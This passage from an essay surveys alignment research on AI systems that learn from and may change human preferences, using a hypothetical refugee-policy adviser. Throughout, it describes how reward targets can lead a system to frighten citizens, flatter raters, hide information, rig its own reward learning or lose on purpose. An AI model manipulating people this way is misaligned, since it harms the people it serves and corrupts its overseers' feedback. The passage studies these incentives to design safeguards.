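The real-time target can favour a change that a person rejects both beforehand and afterwards. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person at first scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Once influenced, the person scores both more generously, giving inaction 25 and influence 20. In either state, the person prefers inaction by 5 points. Over three steps, constant inaction totals 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping totals 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. An adviser could gain in the same way from anything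 that led citizens to give higher survey scores, even if they liked its policies no better.

Carroll and colleagues identify two disputed assumptions behind the claim, which a defender of the real-time target might make, that the system ought to convert Bob if he really gets 100 points of benefit from each conspiracy theory. One is that scores from different states of mind share a common scale, and the other is that it makes sense to add them up over time. Bob's scores would also be poor evidence if he chose them strategically. Original Bob could lower his score for conspiracy theories until the system no longer gained by converting him. Converted Bob could then raise his score until the system gained by it again, and neither would ever have reason to stop.

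The final target uses only the scores that people give at the end, on the grounds that people often judge better in hindsight. It rewards the adviser for alarming citizens even if the adviser plans just one year ahead, because alarmed citizens will score the year's bulletins at 100 when they look back, while citizens who stayed calm will give their ordinary year only 10.

The final target can also undermine instructions people give to protect themselves from their later wishes. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who wants to be healthier and asks her AI assistant to refuse her future orders for unhealthy food. If developers trained the assistant to maximise her eventual satisfaction, it might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then be satisfied with an outcome that might have horrified her when she made the request.

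If each piece of an answer counts as a step, the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles the final target, because raters score an answer after they have read it. An answer can then earn a higher score by flattering the rater or hiding information. If a whole answer counts as one step, the same training looks more like the myopic target. Carroll and colleagues' comparisons assume that the system can infer a rater's state of mind from its data. If it can't, the scores it learns will mix ratings from many people in many moods, which is unlikely to balance those people's preferences in the right way.

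### Fixing the target at the start

A government could try to remove the incentive by surveying citizens once and permanently using their answers as the adviser's target. The adviser would then gain nothing by changing what citizens say later. With Bob's numbers, this target works well if citizens were calm when they answered.

If the government ran its survey during a frightening year, the adviser would earn 100 for every year with bulletins and lose 100 for every year without them, whatever citizens later thought. If an unusually quiet year calmed them anyway and they asked for ordinary news, the adviser would bring back the bulletins. Its score would still depend on the attitudes of the frightening year, so the fixed target would produce lock-in.

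New surveys every few years may not undo the adviser's influence, because the adviser keeps citizens alarmed between surveys, and alarmed citizens ask for more bulletins.

The same could happen to one person using a chatbot. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy habits of thought when a therapy chatbot first learns his preferences. If its developers then train it on long simulated conversations and use those preferences to score them, the chatbot may encourage habits that Charlie would otherwise have come to question.

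A system whose target is fixed by people's original attitudes can also be rewarded for actions that change those attitudes. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek most wants to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it and score each further step at −10. An assistant that follows his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one. It gets no reward for the change in his attitude, which is a side effect of the life he originally scored highest. Because the assistant uses only his original scores, it would make the same choice even if he later scored each step at −1,000.

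Citizens could be in Derek's position if they at first wanted the country to admit every refugee who applied, then turned against this policy because towns became crowded. An adviser with an initial target would keep recommending open admission, because citizens would have approved of it at the time of the first survey. Designers who think a different set of attitudes is correct could fix the target there instead, but following those attitudes might also change people so that they opposed the result.

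### How far ahead the system plans

In Bob's example, stopping the system from planning three steps ahead would remove its incentive to convert him. Compared with inaction, converting him loses 110 points at the first step and gains 90 at each later step, so the system needs two later steps to come out ahead. If converted Bob scored conspiracy theories at only 11, each later step would gain 1 point, and the system would need 110 later steps to break even.

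Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for the real-time target. Their theorem covers a finite, deterministic model in which the person has two possible cognitive states and can move irreversibly from the first to the second. If some policy earns a higher long-run average score after the change than any policy can earn without it, then every optimal policy over a long enough horizon makes the change.

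In the proof, whatever the system loses in the steps before it can change the person is fixed, but the gain from the change grows with every step afterward. A finite model has a finite number of fixed policies to compare, so beyond some horizon, changing the person does better than every policy that leaves the person alone.

This result holds however strongly people object beforehand, because the later gains eventually outweigh any finite objection. The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he can change back, but the arithmetic is the same for him. The theorem doesn't give the length of the horizon required, and if each later gain is small, that horizon could be longer than any government would plan for.

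A shorter horizon can prevent influence that takes more steps than the system plans for, and it can remove the reward for influence whose benefits come late. But it also makes the system ignore delayed harms. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets more engagement at first but leaves readers disillusioned with everything the app recommends. A myopic recommender chooses clickbait every time it has a trusting reader, while one that plans further ahead mostly avoids it. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon may also let a recommender discover slower strategies, such as building an addictive habit in users.

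Sometimes influence scores higher than inaction only at intermediate horizons. In one of Carroll and colleagues' constructed cases, inaction earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points at each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, with the reward falling by one point per step. Over five steps, influence totals 4 points and inaction 5. Over six, influence leads by 10 to 6. It stays ahead until the horizon reaches 16 steps, when inaction leads by 16 to 15. Frightening bulletins might follow this pattern if citizens gradually tired of them. Someone who shortened the adviser's horizon from 20 years to 10 to make it safer would then have given it an incentive to frighten citizens.

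Planning only one step ahead has another weakness, shown in the table of targets. A myopic adviser sustains an alarm that began for other reasons, such as a real attack or an earlier government's propaganda, even though it doesn't start one itself.

It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Carroll and colleagues consider a recommender that picks whichever video it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session, as YouTube's did in 2016. It chooses one video at a time without an explicit plan, but its prediction includes everything the user will watch afterwards, which depends partly on the recommender's later choices. Retraining on new data updates the predictions to reflect how the recommender currently chooses videos, and picking the video with the best new prediction improves on those choices. Carroll and colleagues argue that if the predictions are accurate enough, repeating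 these two steps leads to the same behaviour as planning over the whole session.

An adviser that chose each year's policy by predicted approval over the next five years could similarly come to act as though it planned five years ahead. Inaccurate predictions and changing audiences would weaken this effect. Carroll and colleagues say that researchers have yet to study how much these factors weaken it in real recommenders.

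### Assistants that follow past values

Between a target fixed for good and one that follows every change of mood, designers can choose a target that updates slowly. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, argue that this can slow changes in social norms if most people use personal AI assistants. Each assistant in their model keeps an estimate of its user's values and updates it as follows:

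new estimate = (1 − λ) × old estimate + λ × user's current values

A small learning rate λ gives an assistant whose estimate mostly reflects who the user used to be. The user changes too. Leaving out the influence of friends and random exploration, which the full model includes, the rule is

new values = old values + α × (assistant's estimate − old values) + w × (best-fitting values − old values)

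The best-fitting values are those that would serve people best under current conditions, and w is how quickly people learn them from experience. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "alignment strength" for α, which measures how strongly an assistant that acts consistently on its estimate pulls the user towards that estimate.

If conditions change at a steady rate, these two rules imply that the user's values eventually trail the best-fitting values by

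years behind = (1/w) × (1 + α/λ)

With invented values of w = 0.1, α = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, and one update a year, people's values would be 10 years behind the best fit without an assistant and 30 years behind with one. The lag would be 12 years if the assistant replaced its whole estimate each year (λ = 1). If the assistant never updated (λ = 0), it would keep its initial target, and people would fall further behind every year. With that same assistant, after a single lasting change such as the end of a war, people's values would move only a third of the way to the new best fit and stay there.

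People might not notice the delay. In the model, how much someone uses an assistant depends on how closely its estimate matches their values, not on how well either suits current conditions. Tomašev and colleagues call the result a trust trap, in which user and assistant agree with each other while both become less suited to the world around them. They also cite the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's view that scarcity in people's formative years favours conformity and security, while stability leaves more room for autonomy. If he is right, assistants that learned their users' values in dangerous years could keep those values in place after the danger had passed.

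The lock-in follows largely from the assumption that assistants pull people towards their past values. Tomašev and colleagues support this assumption with experiments in which AI systems changed people's opinions by arguing for or expressing particular views. Those experiments don't show whether an assistant that remembers someone's old opinions draws them back to those opinions. The model also assumes that some set of values fits current conditions best, though Tomašev and colleagues say they make no ethical claim about those values. The pull towards past values could be useful in a brief scare, when an assistant that is slow to change would help keep its users' attitudes steady.

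### Choosing what to learn

A system can also get a more convenient target without changing anyone, by choosing how it learns about people. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that learn their goals while already acting on them.

The running example is a child who asks one parent for career advice and treats the answer as final. If the parent says "banker", the child's reward function will reward being a banker, and likewise for "doctor". Rewards come more easily to bankers, so the child gets 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor". Whether the child can take advantage of this difference depends on the prior, which is the probability of each answer the parents might give.

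| Prior | Expected reward from asking the mother | Expected reward from asking the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and each career is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

A learning process is riggable if the system's actions can change the expected reward function, which is the average of the reward functions it might learn, weighted by their probabilities. The process is riggable when the child knows that the parents will disagree, because the child then learns nothing from the advice and determines the career by choosing which parent to ask. With the other two priors, either career is equally likely whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable.

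A process is uninfluenceable if facts about the world determine the reward function and the system can only discover them. If the parents are sure to agree, there is a fact about which career they favour, and either parent can reveal it. If all four combinations are possible, the mother might favour banking and the father medicine. The child doesn't know what each parent favours, but the choice of parent still determines the career. The post *Uninfluenceable learning agents* describes an uninfluenceable process as one that is unriggable given all the background information about the universe.

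The refugee adviser could rig its learning by choosing when to survey citizens. Suppose it knows that they will ask for sealed camps in the week after an attack and for ordinary housing in a quiet week, and that it can satisfy a demand for camps more easily. It will then survey them after an attack. Each answer would be sincere, and nobody's attitudes would need to change.

Armstrong and colleagues show that a riggable process can lead a system to choose an action that is worse according to every reward function it might learn. To adapt their example, suppose the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, and that asking the mother loses 2 points in either career. The banker's reward function gives 10 points for asking the father and 8 for asking the mother, while the doctor's gives 1 and −1. Both give more points for asking the father. But the child compares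 the 8 points from asking the mother and becoming a banker with the 1 point from asking the father and becoming a doctor, and so asks the mother. The real-time target led to a similar mistake with the generous scorer, who preferred inaction in both states.

Unriggable learning is not enough to prevent manipulation. In another of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a coin toss decides which side a system will play in a game of chess. After heads, it plays white and earns 1 if white wins. After tails, it plays black and earns 1 if white doesn't win. Before the toss, the system can swap the two rewards without changing the sides. Each reward still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, the system is rewarded for playing badly whichever way the coin lands, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

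A national average could hide something similar in the refugee case. Suppose half the towns have empty flats and half don't, and that welcoming and wary towns are equally common in both groups. The adviser could use local news to make the towns with flats welcoming and the towns without them wary. The adviser could then easily give every town what its residents wanted. Average concern for refugees across the country would stay the same, so checking it would not reveal the influence.

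Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The reverse holds in expectation if the set of possible environments is large enough. They offer a counterfactual method for making any learning process uninfluenceable.

Uninfluenceable learning stops a system from changing its target, but not from changing people's attitudes. The answers citizens gave before the adviser first acted are an uninfluenceable target because the adviser can't alter them afterwards. It may still score higher by changing the citizens, just as Derek's assistant does by making him a poet.

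## Whether counterfactual attitudes escape the system's influence

Designers can define a system's target as what people would think under conditions that stay the same whatever the system does. This prevents the system from influencing the target without tying the target to an old survey.

Suppose citizens give a refugee's interests 60% of the weight of a fellow citizen's when they feel secure, and 20% when they are frightened. An adviser whose target is the weight citizens currently express can lower that target from 60% to 20% by frightening them. If its target is instead the weight they would give if they felt secure, frightening them doesn't change the target, because frightened citizens would still give 60% if they felt secure.

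In this argument, people's concern results from their conditions and their dispositions, meaning how they tend to respond to given conditions. The definition of the target fixes only the conditions, so the adviser must also leave the dispositions unchanged and be able to find out what they are.

### Taking the world without the system as the standard

Armstrong and colleagues explain their counterfactual method with an envelope. A system told to maximise whatever reward somebody will have written in the envelope an hour from now can write the note itself. If it is instead told to maximise the reward that the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the system on, writing a note doesn't help, because that note carries no information about what would otherwise have been there.

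To apply the method generally, designers choose a default policy, such as doing nothing. For each way the world might be, they work out what would have happened under that policy and apply the original learning process to this imagined history. The result depends only on facts about the world, so the process is uninfluenceable.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that moves on a grid of 12 squares and is in the position of the child choosing a career. Money lies just north of its starting square and a stethoscope just south. The money gives a reward of 10 if banking is the right career, the stethoscope gives 1 if medicine is, and each move subtracts 0.1. The father stands one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. A standard robot gives both careers equal weight until it asks a parent, then adopts the career that parent recommends. For the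 counterfactual robot, the default policy is to walk to the mother, so the right career is whichever one she would recommend. The rewards below count her answer as correct for both robots.

| What the parents would say | Standard robot | Reward | Counterfactual robot | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money at once | 9.9 |
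| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | Asks the mother | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, each career equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | Asks the father | 5.2 |

In the second row, the standard robot already knows that either parent would say "doctor". It avoids asking because its learning process gives it half credit for the money, worth 4.9 in all, as long as that process counts the answer as uncertain.

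The counterfactual robot does at least as well in every row, but the mother's answer is correct only because Armstrong and colleagues chose a default policy that leads to her. If the default had been to walk west, the father's answer would have been correct. The method prevents a system from choosing its own authority by having the designers choose it instead. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a learning process that people can modify while the system runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent".

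Carroll and colleagues offer two targets that allow for people changing over time. The natural-shifts target scores each step by the attitudes people would have had then if the system had done nothing. The constrained target uses people's actual attitudes at each step but permits only policies under which those attitudes develop just as they would have without the system.

The natural-shifts target and the constrained target can both end an alarm that the four targets in the previous section would have kept going. If citizens get ordinary news when the adviser does nothing, those who start alarmed would be calm from the second year. An adviser with the natural-shifts target therefore issues bulletins for one more year, because alarmed citizens want them, and then stops for good. An adviser with the constrained target stops at once.

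The natural-shifts target can still reward influence. Derek would have kept wanting to be a poet if left alone, so his assistant makes him one, and he hates it. A recommender with this target serves clickbait because every step is scored by the preferences of readers who have never had the chance to become disillusioned. The constrained target avoids both results, but in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples its only optimal policy is to do nothing.

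### Ignoring one path of influence

A less drastic approach blocks the reward for influencing attitudes and leaves the system free to act on everything else. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a part of the world "delicate state" if its reward is hard to specify and deliberate action on it can easily do harm. Political beliefs may be an example. Designers who don't want to decide which beliefs citizens should hold can try to ensure that the system gets no reward from controlling those beliefs.

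A path-specific objective does this by counting only the effects that reach the reward without passing through the delicate state:

score of a policy = reward(the policy's other effects, attitudes as they would be under a default policy)

The refugee adviser would predict how a policy changes housing and jobs, but it would score those changes using the attitudes citizens would have had under the default. So it would get no credit for approval it won by frightening citizens.

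In a toy example, a robot is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the robot can push them into a river. An ordinary robot does so, but one with a path-specific objective takes the long route, because it scores the short one as if the person were still standing there.

Farquhar and colleagues say that this makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but doesn't break when used as a mallet.

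### Extrapolating from the people who exist

Designers can take an improved version of people as the standard, instead of a world without AI. The best-known proposal is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004). In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In one sense, Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and if they had developed further together. The AI would act where the extrapolated wishes of many people agree.

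In principle, coherent extrapolated volition would start from a detailed model of each person's mind and predict the result of giving that person more knowledge, a year to think, or fifty years to mature. Yudkowsky meant this as a first procedure that could replace itself with a better one, and warned that his essay on it was already partly out of date.

Carroll and colleagues classify the proposal as a privileged target, which scores everything by one set of attitudes that the designers consider correct, whether or not anyone ever holds them. A more modest target of the same kind is what citizens would think if they were secure and well informed.

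### A baseline that is already frightened

The choice between these standards can determine which policy is chosen. For example, a government might have to house refugees either in a border town's 300 empty flats or in a sealed camp. A smuggling gang has been shooting at its rivals in the town, but the shootings are rumoured to be the work of refugees. Suppose that, compared with the camp, using the flats would leave residents 40 points worse off because of disruption and refugees 100 points better off. The flats are then the better choice if residents give refugees' interests more than 40% of the weight they give their own.

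| Standard | Weight given to refugees | Flats compared with camp | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-AI baseline | 20% | 0.2 × 100 − 40 = −20 | Camp |
| Secure and informed | 60% | 0.6 × 100 − 40 = +20 | Flats |

Better surveys would not settle the matter, because both weights may already be accurate.

The adviser's influence makes the no-AI baseline a worse guide. Suppose its advice on policing drives out the gang in the first year, and residents' concern rises to 60%. If the gang would otherwise have stayed, the natural-shifts target remains at 20%. The adviser keeps recommending the camp because residents would have been frightened without its help, even though they are now safe. If the camp then alarms them, their concern may fall back to 20%, and the baseline will look accurate.

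Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that neither of their baseline targets allows for a system that helps people improve on what they would otherwise have become. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite feminist and critical race scholars who argue that preferences formed under structural inequality, including those about risk and obedience, should not be taken at face value. Attitudes produced by a gang raise a similar doubt.

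Designers could address this by using the secure-and-informed standard, but they would then have to defend a moral choice that probably favours inclusion. A more cautious government could act only where both standards agree, but it would then get no advice about frightened towns like this one, where the standards differ most.

### Evidence that passes through the system

An adviser that can't change a counterfactual fact may still control the evidence for it. A good reply is that an uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. If the adviser has an accurate model of how fear affects survey answers, it will correct for fear when it surveys people after an attack, so it can't expect to push its estimate in a direction of its choosing.

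The protection depends on how accurate the model is. In the border town, fear lowers residents' answers by 40 points, from 60% to 20%. Suppose the designers assumed a drop of only 15 points. After adjustment, a survey of frightened residents would give 20 + 15 = 35%, which is low enough to justify the camp, while a survey of calm residents would give 60%. If the adviser scores higher when it recommends camps, perhaps because they are easier to run, training will favour surveying people when they are afraid, even though the official target is still what secure residents would think.

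More data may not correct the model. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, beyond a single time step, experiments alone cannot identify the effects that a path-specific objective needs. Researchers can observe a town with a policy or without it, but not one that combines the policy's effects on housing with the attitudes that would have developed without the policy. Calculating that combination requires further assumptions about cause and effect, which designers can build into a simulation but can't take for granted in a real town.

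Asking people also influences them. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people viewed a medical treatment more favourably when told its survival rate than when told its death rate, although the odds were identical. "What secure citizens would say" therefore depends on how the question is worded.

A government could assign measurement to an independent office instead of the adviser. The office could write the questions in advance and run surveys on fixed dates, and some towns could stay outside the adviser's reach for comparison. Those towns would forgo any benefits from the adviser, and news and people would still travel between them and the rest of the country. They would also help estimate only the no-AI baseline. To learn what secure and informed people think, the office would need towns that are secure for reasons unrelated to the adviser, and such towns probably differ in wealth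 and many other ways. If the adviser had left nobody in the country secure, the estimate would depend on its designers' initial assumptions.

### Children who grow up under the adviser

Even if every survey were accurate and the definition of "secure" never changed, the adviser could still shift the target by changing people's dispositions. Suppose that, when secure, adults who grew up before the adviser existed give refugees' interests a weight of 60%, while those who grew up with its daily bulletins give them only 30%. If 2% of the population is replaced each year, the average weight among secure citizens falls below 40% after about 33 years, and the adviser will then switch from recommending flats to recommending camps.

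How likely this is depends on whether childhood fixes people's concern, which Clarke doubts. Kanwal and Tran cite cross-national surveys in which generational differences in values are closely linked to economic security and stable institutions. This is consistent with childhood having a lasting effect, but generations also differ in many other ways.

Coherent extrapolated volition has the same weakness, because it starts from the minds that exist. Yudkowsky treats infants as a hard case. Nothing in a six-month-old's mind amounts to a wish to become an adult human, so extrapolating from each infant separately could produce very strange results. Yudkowsky proposes extrapolating from humanity as a whole, so that other people's wishes for children count too. This helps with infants, but not if the system has already shaped the adults. Yudkowsky also recognises that the procedure is circular,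 because it depends on what people will value in the future, and its own output is one of the main forces shaping that future. The essay leaves open how to prevent an infinite regress.

One fix is to extrapolate only from people who were alive when the system started. Their dispositions at that point are already established, but this permanently ties the target to one generation's attitudes, including any wariness it acquired from earlier dangers. People born later count only as far as that generation would have wanted them to.

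The other fix is to add upbringing to the specified conditions and ask what citizens would think if they had grown up secure and without the adviser. There would be little evidence to go on, since no child in the country may have had such an upbringing, and whoever described the upbringing would determine much of the answer. The no-AI baseline also becomes harder to use after several decades, because different policies will have changed who had children with whom, and some of the adviser's citizens would never have been born without it.

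### Bringing the imagined conditions about

An adviser can test a claim about what citizens would think if they were secure and informed by creating those conditions and then asking them. This would normally be better evidence than a calculation. But "secure and informed" leaves many details unspecified, and the adviser decides them.

Suppose the adviser predicts that secure and informed residents of the border town would give refugees a weight of 35%. It recommends the camp, with patrols around it and accurate news about what it costs. Residents feel safe, never meet a refugee, and say 35%. Had the adviser predicted 65%, it would have recommended the flats, more jobs and equally accurate news about the new neighbours, and residents who felt just as safe might have said 65%. Either prediction would have come true, as several different forecasts could in the mathematical models. The target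 would be self-fulfilling even though the designers had defined it counterfactually.

If the privileged target never changes, the adviser gets no extra reward for this agreement. It does get one if designers update the target from the new answers, or judge the adviser by how well its predictions turn out. No real test can meet the most demanding standards. Carroll and colleagues note that the philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer, whose reactions were supposed to settle moral questions, would have to be omniscient.

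Yudkowsky's essay contains a partial remedy. It calls the unpredictability of an extrapolated wish its "spread". Where the spread is large because the answer depends on decisions people have not yet made, the AI should wait and leave their options open. It should also need less agreement to prevent something than to steer people towards one particular future. In the border town, the adviser would have to notice that secure residents might say either 35% or 65%, and avoid commitments that would make one answer permanent. But refugees have to live somewhere during the delay, and where they live will also affect what residents think.

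Yudkowsky considers a second safeguard, a "Last Judge" who looks at the predicted outcome before the system starts and answers only yes or no. The system would not yet have shaped this person's attitudes. But Yudkowsky doubts that horror at the outcome would be good evidence against it, since even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000. Such a veto protects people from manipulation by letting present attitudes restrict the future.

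Secrecy might also reduce the effect. People who hear that their wiser selves support a policy may come to support it for that reason. Yudkowsky recommends that the system neither argue with people nor show them its reasoning, so that they keep inventing their own philosophies. But then people can't check whether it has extrapolated their attitudes correctly.

### Influence without an incentive

Even if designers solved all of these problems and the adviser gained nothing by changing anyone's attitudes, its policies would still change them. Farquhar and colleagues show this in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users become more interested in whatever they see. Ordinary training favoured recommenders that made users' tastes more predictable. Path-specific objectives slowed the change in tastes with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to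 training time. Tastes still drifted, because an accurate recommender keeps showing people the same topics, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

A system can also exploit its own accidents. When the ice-cream robot acts at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushes the person into the river by mistake. It then takes the short route, which raises its average reward from 1 to 1.43. Farquhar and colleagues think such responsiveness is often desirable. But suppose the refugee adviser mistakenly reports an attack. If its objective treats citizens' current state as fixed at each step, it will now score policies by the attitudes of frightened people and may give them the bulletins they ask for. Using a simulated world without the adviser as the baseline would avoid this, but that world is hard to estimate, and people in it may also be frightened.

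Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people manage to think for themselves even though others pull them in many directions. They add that stability is hard to prove, but a single example can disprove it. Moral concern seems unlikely to be stable if Buchanan and Powell are right, because a border policy changes people's sense of safety whatever its purpose. Accidental effects may not cancel out. If bad reports about outsiders shift moral concern more than good ones do, errors that are equally common in both directions could still reduce it over time.

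The constrained target would rule out these side effects, because it forbids influence whatever the reason. For a government, this is close to forbidding policy. It is not clear what doing nothing about a border would mean, since leaving it open, closing it and keeping last year's rules all affect how secure people are. Carroll and colleagues face the same difficulty in their clickbait example. They take the default to be whatever a site that ranks by upvotes would show, and call this choice somewhat arbitrary.

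A looser rule would permit some influence but suspend the adviser's policies if independent survey results shifted by more than a set amount. Somebody would then have to decide how much change is acceptable, and whether a rise in concern caused by safer streets should count against the adviser in the same way as a fall caused by a false report.

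## When changing people's circumstances serves them

Most people would blame an adviser that turned citizens against refugees with a false report, but would probably thank one whose policing made citizens safer and therefore more generous. Yet the two changes can be equally large, and people may approve of either once it has happened.

### Two towns with the same scores

Suppose the refugee adviser is responsible for a calm town and a wary one. It could alarm the calm town with daily bulletins about danger. It could make the wary town secure through a programme of policing, jobs and housing that residents share with refugees. Before they change, residents of both towns score a year of inaction by the adviser at 10 and a year of action at −100. Afterwards, they score action at 100 and inaction at −100. Wary residents resent the programme as a reward for strangers, but once secure, they would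 hate to lose it. If the adviser stops, each town returns to its original state.

These are the numbers for Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist, and for Diana, whom an AI trainer can nudge to exercise. With the real-time target and a horizon of at least three years, the adviser alarms the calm town and makes the wary one feel secure. With the initial target, it leaves both alone. Carroll and colleagues argue that no objective based only on the scores and the ways people change can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. The same is true of the two towns, so an adviser with such an objective will either frighten the calm town or leave the wary one afraid.

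One objection is that the model omits facts that distinguish the towns, such as how many people get shot and whether the bulletins are true. If it included them, the towns would no longer match. Carroll and colleagues consider this objection but doubt that designers could elicit everything relevant from people, so a real system might still learn the same scores for both cases. Even a full record of the facts would not show the adviser which of them matter.

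One way to distinguish the towns is to ask whether each policy would be worth adopting if it left everyone's attitudes as they were. Driving out a violent gang passes this test because it saves lives, but the bulletins fail. The test is better than asking only whether a town told the truth, because an accurate daily list of every crime by a refugee could frighten people badly, and a false assurance could calm them while a real danger grew. It is less useful for schools or therapy, where changing people is much of the point.

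The constrained target permits only policies that leave attitudes on the course they would take without the AI. The adviser therefore could not drive out the border town's gang, because residents who stopped hearing gunfire would become more generous. They would have to keep living with the shootings so that their opinion of refugees stayed the same. Hardly anyone in the town, even among those who dislike refugees, would want this. It also would not protect attitudes from outside influence, because the gang is already influencing them.

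### Why later approval is weak evidence

Asking people afterwards whether they are glad of the change would not help the adviser distinguish the two towns, because the alarmed residents of one and the secure residents of the other will both say yes.

Approval is evidence that a change was good only if it is more common after good changes than after harmful ones. Suppose 90% of people approve after a change that was good for them, 80% approve after a harmful change that also altered their standards, and the rest regret the change. If good and harm were equally likely beforehand, one person's approval raises the probability of good only from 50% to about 53%. Regret would be stronger evidence, raising the probability of harm from 50% to about 67%, because the person regrets the change despite its effect on their standards.

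*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) applies similar reasoning to what people buy or spend time on. The more power an AI system has over how preferences form, the less these choices show about welfare. The paper therefore calls for more safeguards from more powerful systems, including disclosure, ways to contest and reverse the influence, and independent measures of well-being. For the two towns, those measures might include injuries, sleep and employment. Reversal would not help much with the two towns, since residents of either would reject the adviser's action again once its effects wore off.

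Researchers who study real conversations with chatbots still need a workable rule. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) counts a changed view as genuine moral learning if the user reflects on the AI's perspective, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the result authentically represents their values. Requiring reflection gives some protection against flattery and pressure. But the rule probably misses the most successful manipulation, because an influence strong enough to change what feels authentic to the user would meet the last condition.

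### How the change came about

If we can't judge a change by the resulting attitude or by people's approval of it, we might be able to judge it by the process that produced the attitude. In *Premise one*, Ammann (2023) argues that human values are malleable. The post is part of *The Value Change Problem*, a series whose main claim is that AI systems should neither cause value change illegitimately nor prevent legitimate value change. For Ammann, legitimacy depends on how a change happens, not on whether the new values are better.

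The series illustrates this with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening to jazz and going to concerts until he enjoys it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Finley starts with no view of jazz and becomes obsessed after a recommender system keeps serving videos about it. Ammann suggests that the cases differ in how far people direct the change themselves and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have quit at any time, Elsa mostly could not, and Finley's case has some features of both.

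This works well for the adviser's news service, which resembles Finley's recommender, but it is harder to apply to safety. Daniel directed his own change when he learned to like jazz, but nobody becomes less afraid that way. A child who grows up on a quiet street has no more control over that influence than a child who grows up near gunfire. If legitimate change had to be self-directed, neither childhood would count as a legitimate influence.

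A political version of the criterion does better. Residents can vote for the policing, read independent reports on it and vote to end it. They could do the same with an honest crime bulletin, but not with a secret campaign to frighten them. Ammann accepts that a concern for legitimacy means giving up some good outcomes. That concern would rule out pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, unless it worked through a process that made the change legitimate for everyone involved. The other half of Ammann's claim counts against inaction, because an adviser that left the gang in place to keep attitudes steady would be preventing a change that residents might legitimately undergo.

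### Asking every state of mind

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal avoids deciding which influences are legitimate. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

expected score of the policy, judged by θ ≥ expected score of inaction, judged by θ

for every reachable state of mind θ, meaning every state that some available policy could produce. Each state of mind judges the whole course of events, including the years when the person would be in a different state. The rule compares each state's scores only with one another, so it doesn't need Bob's scores before and after conversion to share a scale.

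Suppose the refugees in the border town are already in the sealed camp. The table gives invented scores relative to doing nothing, except for the flats, whose scores come from the earlier comparison with the camp.

| Policy | Judged by frightened residents | Judged by secure residents | Unambiguously desirable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive out the gang | 50 | 30 | Yes |
| Move refugees into the flats | −20 | 20 | No |
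| Do both | 30 | 50 | Yes |
| Issue daily bulletins | 20 | −100 | No |

Most people would want this result in the cases of the gang and the bulletins. The adviser may make the town safe even though doing so will change the residents' attitudes, because they want the gang gone whether they feel frightened or secure.

Carroll and colleagues then discard any passing policy if another passing policy scores at least as well with every state of mind and better with at least one. They call the combined rule ParetoUD. Driving out the gang alone and doing both each survive, so the rule leaves the choice between them open. Frightened residents would much rather have the policing without the refugees next door. But because the first test compares every policy with inaction, a government can get an unwanted measure approved by attaching it to one that residents badly need.

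Only inaction passes with Bob's and Diana's numbers, and the same is true for the calm and wary towns. The rule therefore protects the calm town but leaves the wary one afraid. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is conservative, and say that if only inaction passes, it may be worth asking whether to build the system at all.

A more persuasive adviser would also face more vetoes. Suppose it could run a propaganda campaign that made residents admire the gang. Their admiration would count against the policing even if nobody ever ran the campaign, because it would be a reachable state of mind. Designers could exclude attitudes that only propaganda would produce, but they would be deciding which influences are legitimate after all.

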